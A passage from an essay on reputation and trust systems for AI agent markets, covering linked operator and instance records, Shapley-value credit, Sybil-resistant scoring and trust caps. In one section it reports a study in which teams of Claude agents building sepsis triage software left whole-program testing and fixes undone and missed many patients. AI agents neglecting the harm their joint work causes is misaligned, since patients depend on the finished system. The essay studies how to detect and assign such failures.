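Limits like these protect users from a neighbour who floods a website. They would do little about the fleet that fails at 2%, because every instance could stay within its limit while doing slightly worse work than it should. A website could count complaints for the anchor as a whole, but it would depend on the anchor to find one careless operator among the operators it had approved.

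### Teams in which nobody checks the whole job

Blame can also spread without anyone intending it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

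Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. It was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The programmers in a team tended to keep to their own part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program and discover that it was missing patients, and when they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for about 84% of the original gap. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours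 from the transcripts, but it was told how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels.

On this task, telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code, raised the average score by 26 points. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32. The results were less clear for teams that built a news recommender. For those teams, the safety lead alone helped inconsistently, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

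None of these agents had a reputation to protect or was trying to hide misconduct, so the experiment cannot show how scoring would change their behaviour. But it suggests that a job can go badly even if every agent does its part as instructed. Eight programmers could each earn a good mark for a working module while the hospital received software that missed patients. A mark for the whole job, on the record of the operator that organised the team, would record the failure. If the operator had named a safety lead, the mark could reasonably go on that agent's record too, because the lead had the duty and the power to fix the program.

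The experiment also weakens the case for judging a team by its model's record. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest, about 3 points, on the recommender. A customer who knew only how well a single agent performed could not have predicted either gap.

Even an operator's record can miss a failure when several operators share a job. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes an agent from one company that hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third's. If their interaction causes harm, the victim may be unable to establish whose agent was at fault. She wants the law to require a log of every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also suggests that legislators could presume that the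 developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible, unless it can show otherwise. A reputation system could similarly put a complaint on the record of the operator whose agent coordinated the job, and let that operator have it moved if the logs showed that another company's agent was at fault.

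## Linked records at several levels

When a team of agents fails at a job, the failure can count against both the operator and the agent that led the team. An ordinary complaint could also count at several levels. If the travel agency's refund agent stalls a customer, the complaint is evidence about that instance, about the prompt and tools it shares with the agency's other refund agents, about the agency and, more weakly, about the model. On this view, a market should keep *linked records*, a separate one at each level, rather than a single record at one level, and decide how evidence in one record should affect the others. Three recent proposals each contain part of such a system.

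### Scoring the parts of an agent

*The wrapper problem* argues that a score for a whole agent hides which of its components produced the results. It proposes that each agent declare its model, tools and other components when it registers. Each component would build up a score in each field of work, based on the results of all the agents that use it. A new agent would start with the results expected from its components' scores, and its own score would reflect only how far it did better or worse than that. The post treats this difference as a measure of how well the agent orchestrates its components.

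Toolmakers would benefit too. At present, the maker of a good flight-search tool can't tell from agents' ratings that the tool is why some of them do well. If the tool had its own score, a fault in it would lower that score as well as hurting the agents that used it.

The hard part is dividing the credit. The post calls this a Shapley value problem, after a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Imagine adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one improves the results when it joins. A component's Shapley value is its average improvement:

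$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(\text{earlier parts and } i) - v(\text{earlier parts})\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of components and *v* is the success rate with a given set of them in place. Suppose a basic booking agent gets 60% of trips right. A better model alone raises that to 70%, a better search tool alone raises it to 80%, and the two together raise it to 96%. The model adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 13. The tool adds 20 or 26, so its share is 23. The two shares add up to the full gain of 36 points.

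Customers see only the finished agent, so they would know the 96% and have to find out the other three figures. Ten components give 1,024 combinations to test, and 20 give more than a million.

The post suggests a shortcut for fields such as security auditing, where logs show which tool found which fault. In writing or open-ended reasoning, the model's contribution is so hard to separate from that of the prompts that the market may have to go back to scoring the whole agent. One reply proposes running the same model and tools on the same tasks with different prompts or retry rules, much as Bulut's leaderboard comparisons separated models from scaffolds.

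Tools are made of other software, so the scheme also needs a rule for which layers to score. The original poster would score only the components that agents declare, and agreed with a reply that component scores should exist alongside a score for the whole agent. However, the scheme has no record for the operator, who chose the components and can replace a bad one.

### Records by task and authority by degrees

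Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, divide the record by type of work. Each agent would have a separate "reputation card" for debugging, security auditing and so on. Each entry on a card gives the outcome of a task and the method used to verify it. Stronger checks count for more, so a review by an expert who tries to break the work outweighs an automated test, which outweighs a scan of the code.

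In their example, two agents compete to audit a program that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success and the second has completed 50 with 88%, so a single score would probably favour the first. But the first has done only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked, while the second has done 30 with 85% success, which experts reviewed. The system doesn't count the debugging tasks and ranks the second agent higher. It could still consider the first if that agent put down a larger deposit.

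Separate cards protect well against an agent that collects easy ratings and then moves on to harder work. They don't protect against resets, because every entry belongs to an agent and the design has no field for the operator or the model. Chishti and colleagues leave open how newcomers should start, and present the design as a concept but do not test it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a threshold that each customer sets for a particular job. Trust determines how much the agent may do alone, an arrangement the paper calls "graduated authority". A low-trust agent works under supervision and with a cap on the value of its transactions, while a highly trusted one works with little interference. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, it immediately loses its permissions, and so do any agents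 it has passed them to.

The operator comes into this framework mainly through permissions. For routine jobs that are easy to undo, an agent can receive standing permissions because of the organisation it belongs to. An agent that hands on part of a job may pass on only the permissions that part requires. Neither rule limits the total permissions held by one operator's agents. Tomašev and colleagues list Sybil attacks among the threats to their system, but they give no rule for dividing trust among those agents. If every untrusted agent may spend $100 unsupervised, an operator with 1,000 of them may spend $100,000.

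| Proposal | What it keeps a record of | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *The wrapper problem* | Model, tools, orchestration and the whole agent | The operator |
| Chishti and colleagues | Each agent, separately for each type of task | The model, configuration and operator |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Each agent, with permissions that can depend on its organisation | A limit on one operator's agents taken together |

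### Borrowing evidence from the group

None of the three gives a formula for combining an instance's record with its operator's. A simple one extends the method used earlier to give a new instance a starting estimate from its model:

$$\text{estimated complaint rate} = \frac{\text{own complaints} + k \times \text{group rate}}{\text{own jobs} + k}$$

As before, the group's record counts as much as *k* of the instance's own jobs, and *k* should be larger when the instances are more alike.

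Suppose the group rate is 1% and *k* is 200, which would suit a group whose true rates typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points. A new instance starts at 1%. After five complaints in its first 100 jobs, its estimate is

$$\frac{5 + 200 \times 0.01}{100 + 200} \approx 2.3\%$$

With *k* at 20, the same record would give 4.3%, and with *k* at 2,000 it would give 1.2%.

If the group is the operator's other instances and their complaint rate is 4%, every new instance starts at 4%. An operator whose whole fleet has become careless therefore gains nothing by replacing instances, and customers don't have to distrust every newcomer in the market to prevent it. The estimate also exposes blame spreading. If all 1,000 instances draw complaints on 2% of their jobs, a typical instance has an estimated rate of 2%, and even one that by luck has no complaints in 100 jobs is estimated at 1.3%.

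Several levels can form a chain, with each level's estimate serving as the group rate for the level below. In the next table, both of the travel agency's agents run on Claude, which draws complaints on 2% of jobs across all operators.

| Record | Own complaints | Borrows from | *k* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 30 in 1,000 jobs | Claude | 200 | 2.8% |
| Booking configuration | 9 in 700 jobs | Travel agency | 100 | 1.5% |
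| Refund configuration | 21 in 300 jobs | Travel agency | 100 | 6.0% |

A new booking instance would start at 1.5% and a new refund instance at 6.0%, whereas a pooled record would start both at 3%. This simple version counts each configuration's jobs twice, because they are also part of the agency's total. A statistician would avoid the double counting by fitting all the levels together.

The formula underestimates the complaint rate of one terrible instance in a good fleet. With a group rate of 1% and *k* at 200, an instance that drew complaints on five of its first ten jobs would have an estimated rate of only 3.3%. Choosing that value of *k* means assuming that instances resemble each other, and a hijacked one doesn't resemble the rest. The market would still need an alarm based on each instance's own complaints.

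The operator also still gains by replacing such an instance, because its successor starts back at 1%. An operator could always keep one cheating instance running and replace it whenever the alarm went off. In response, the market could compare each newcomer with the operator's other recent newcomers before comparing it with the whole fleet. If ten replacements in a row had each drawn five complaints in ten jobs, the eleventh would start at about 17%.

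### Dividing trust among instances

Identical copies of an agent can all inherit the same forecast. Permission to handle money unsupervised is different, because the operator can abuse every copy's permission at once. Suppose an agent has earned the right to handle $2,000 unsupervised. If its operator makes 50 copies and each inherits that right, the operator can steal $100,000, even though the agent's record justified trusting the operator with only $2,000.

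Inherited trust therefore has to be divided. If *T* is the trust that one identity with the whole history would get, then any *N* identities that share the history should satisfy

$$T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_N \leq T$$

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, use a similar condition for networks whose members do work for each other, such as file-sharing networks. They consider an attacker who does some honest work and then creates many identities, each claiming to have worked for the attacker. Their "parallel-report bound" requires that the combined score of these identities be no higher than the score one of them would have had alone. Together with further limits on how trust passes along chains of identities, the bound prevents anyone from turning a finite amount of honest work into unlimited reputation. Stannat and colleagues admit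 that it also gives some honest members lower scores than they deserve.

An agent market could meet the condition by capping the total value of unsupervised jobs that an operator's instances may have in progress. Without a cap, the operator in the earlier example, whose pooled record was worth $200,000, profited by stealing $500 through each of just over 400 instances.

Now suppose the market caps the total at $150,000 and any single job at $10,000. Stealing from 15 jobs of $10,000 would use up the allowance. If each theft again has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the record, the operator has a 79% chance of losing its reputation, so it would lose about $159,000 on average to gain $150,000. A single theft would gain $10,000 at an expected cost of $20,000, and any number of thefts in between would also lose money on average. Opening more instances doesn't help, because 10,000 of them would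 share the same $150,000. A replacement takes over the allowance of the instance it replaces.

This calculation relies on the rule that one recorded cheat destroys the whole record. If the rule tolerated honest mistakes, the cap would limit the damage but would not deter occasional skimping.

New companies need the same treatment. If each may handle $5,000 unsupervised and costs $1,000 to set up, an owner can gain $4,000 by forming a company, stealing the $5,000 and abandoning the company. The starting allowance would have to stay below $1,000 unless the owner had put down a deposit or proved its identity.

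In blockchain systems that require deposits, an attacker can cheat with some identities while keeping others out of it, or cheat with several at once. An operator has a similar choice between cheating with one instance and cheating with many. Chitra, Penna and Schneider prove in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both kinds of attack.

### Why the score needs a trusted starting point

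A market can divide an operator's trust only if it can link that operator to its identities. Otherwise, it needs a score that resists fake identities by itself. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) worked out when such a score can exist.

Their negative result is that no *symmetric* score is proof against Sybil attacks unless it is useless, like one that gives everybody the same mark. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who has rated whom, so two identities that swap places in the pattern also swap scores. An average that counts every rater equally is symmetric.

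An attacker can exploit a symmetric score by copying the whole market. It registers one fake identity for every real one and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real ones do. Each fake then gets the same score as the identity it copies, so the attacker can hire out the fake copy of the best-rated agent. Loiseau's (2016) lecture slides, *Incentives in online systems II*, include a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

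An attacker's mirror-image copy of the network fails if the score starts from something the attacker can't copy, such as the customer's own experience or a few operators the market has checked. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) summarises the result that scores are vulnerable if they are the same for every observer but can be robust if they depend on the observer's position.

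One robust method, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust given. An identity's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting point. If honest parties give an attacker 5 units of trust in total, none of the attacker's fake identities can score more than 5.

But each fake identity can receive 5 units of trust. Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow stops any fake identity from outscoring the attacker but doesn't limit the sum of their scores. A thousand fake identities could hold 5,000 units in total, so a score can pass Cheng and Friedman's test and still break the rule for dividing trust.

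Random-walk methods come closer to dividing trust. Liu and colleagues start a walk at the customer. At each step, the walk either ends or moves to an identity that the current one has rated, with higher ratings making a move more likely. An identity's score is the chance that the walk reaches it. Suppose the walk reaches the travel agency 10% of the time, and the agency vouches equally for ten instances that vouch for nobody else. The walk can move to only one of them, so each scores at most 1%. With 100 instances, each would score at most 0.1%.

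Liu and colleagues prove that an agent cannot raise its own score under this method by adding fake identities. If the walk begins at a random identity instead of at the customer, an attacker can gain by creating so many fakes that walks often begin at one.

In an agent market, the chain of trust could run from the market to a verified operator and from there to the operator's instances. Someone would still have to verify the operators. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without some central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

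### Hidden links, large operators and bad neighbours

An operator with a bad record will want to hide its connection to new instances. Customers can respond by judging an instance with no named operator by the record of other anonymous instances. Suppose anonymous instances draw complaints on 5% of jobs. Any operator with a lower rate does better by giving its name. As the better operators leave the anonymous group, its complaint rate rises, which gives more operators a reason to leave. Eventually the group should consist mostly of the worst operators, along with honest people who lose business because they value their privacy.

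Stopping an operator from hiding selectively is harder. It could put its name on 990 careful instances and cheat with ten anonymous ones. Cheating with the anonymous instances would bring in less, because they would get fewer jobs and a small allowance, but it would never damage the operator's good name. Conversely, strangers could falsely claim to belong to a good operator. A signature from the operator, like the tokens of the proposed A-corp, would deal with that.

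Linked records also favour large operators. A new instance from an established fleet with a 1% complaint rate starts at 1%, while a hobbyist's first agent starts at the rate for new operators, say 3%. Even if the hobbyist's agent is just as good, with *k* at 200 it will need about 600 jobs to bring its estimate down to 1.5%, or six months at 100 jobs a month. The large operator has earned some of this advantage by showing that its agents work well. Scoring components separately would narrow the gap, because a hobbyist who used a well-tested model and tools could start from their records.

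The same formula also penalises a good instance for the poor records of related ones. Suppose an operator with a 4% complaint rate launches a much better agent that draws complaints on only 1% of jobs. With *k* at 200, the new agent will need about 400 jobs to bring its estimate down to 2%. Like the travel agency that neglects its refund agent, this operator has little reason to object, since the poor estimate comes from its own record. An operator that inherits a poor estimate from strangers who use the same model has a better case. A smaller *k* would help it, but would make the estimate less accurate for customers if the strangers' agents are similar.

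### Systems in use

Few working systems combine records at several levels. One of the clearest examples is in email, where Spamhaus lists addresses, ranges and whole networks. It extends blame to a whole network only after the provider has had a chance to remove the spammer, rather than by applying a formula.

For AI agents, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* describes Cairn, a live service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Its collection included 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources when its developers tested its search function. Cairn's score uses a weighted estimate much like the one above:

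$$\text{score} = c\mu + (1-c)\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+3}$$

Here μ is the estimate from an entity's own ratings, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the amount of recent evidence. Cairn scores each entity separately and pulls every score towards a neutral 0.5 instead of towards a group rate. A new agent therefore starts at 0.5 whoever runs it, and an operator whose agent has fallen below that gains from a reset. The operator could also wait, because old ratings lose half their weight every three days and the score drifts back to 0.5. Cairn could link the two levels by replacing the 0.5 with the operator's average, but it would need data on who operates each agent.

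Cairn's developers also tested the scoring method on simulated agents, some of them dishonest. It worked until liars made up nearly half of the raters, then failed abruptly. An operator with enough instances could supply that many liars by itself, so the rule for dividing trust should also apply to an operator's influence as a rater.

Another simulation varied how agents chose whom to deal with. When they chose at random, the system identified persistent liars perfectly. When they refused any agent with a score below 0.5 or too little evidence behind its score, detection dropped sharply, because nobody dealt with the suspects and so no new evidence came in. Choosing agents in proportion to their scores avoided most of this problem, since low-rated agents still got some work. Under a strict cutoff, an honest instance that inherits a bad estimate could get no jobs in which to disprove it. Small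 supervised jobs, of the kind that graduated authority allows, could give it that chance.
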